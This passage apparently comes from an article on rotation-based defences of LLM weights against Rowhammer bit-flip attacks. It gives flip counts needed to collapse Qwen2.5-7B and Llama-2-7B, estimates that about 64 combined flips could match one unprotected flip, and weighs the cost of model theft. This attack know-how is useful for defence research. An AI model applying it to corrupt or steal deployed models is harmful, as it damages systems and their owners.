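| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,133 | 2,048 | 204,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12,197 | 4,095 | 29,400 |

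Every model collapsed, but the attacker had to change thousands of bits instead of one. Current Rowhammer attacks fall far short of making thousands of precisely chosen flips in a single model, but an attacker who can write freely to the GPU's memory could make them. In the same test, changing only one to six bits was enough to collapse models protected by two older defences that don't use rotation.

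An attack may need far fewer changes than the table suggests, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that their figures are not a lower bound. Copying the original fault exactly means making small changes to more than half of the weights in a row, and in Llama-2-7B to nearly all of them. An attacker who only wants the same wrong output could make large changes to a few. In the example with 4,096 entries, each flip has 1/64 of its former effect, so about 64 flips whose effects add up would do as much damage as the original one, provided the rotation leaves the step size unchanged. The gradient-guided search found no such set within 100 flips on the larger models, perhaps because it adds one flip at a time and each flip does little alone.

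Rotation by itself does nothing to stop copying. The rotated file works as well as the original, and a thief who needs the run-time rotations has to copy less than 0.6% more data. Rotation may help the thief slightly, because methods such as QuaRot use it to store a model in fewer bits. Keeping the rotations secret would disguise the weights, as the schemes described earlier do.
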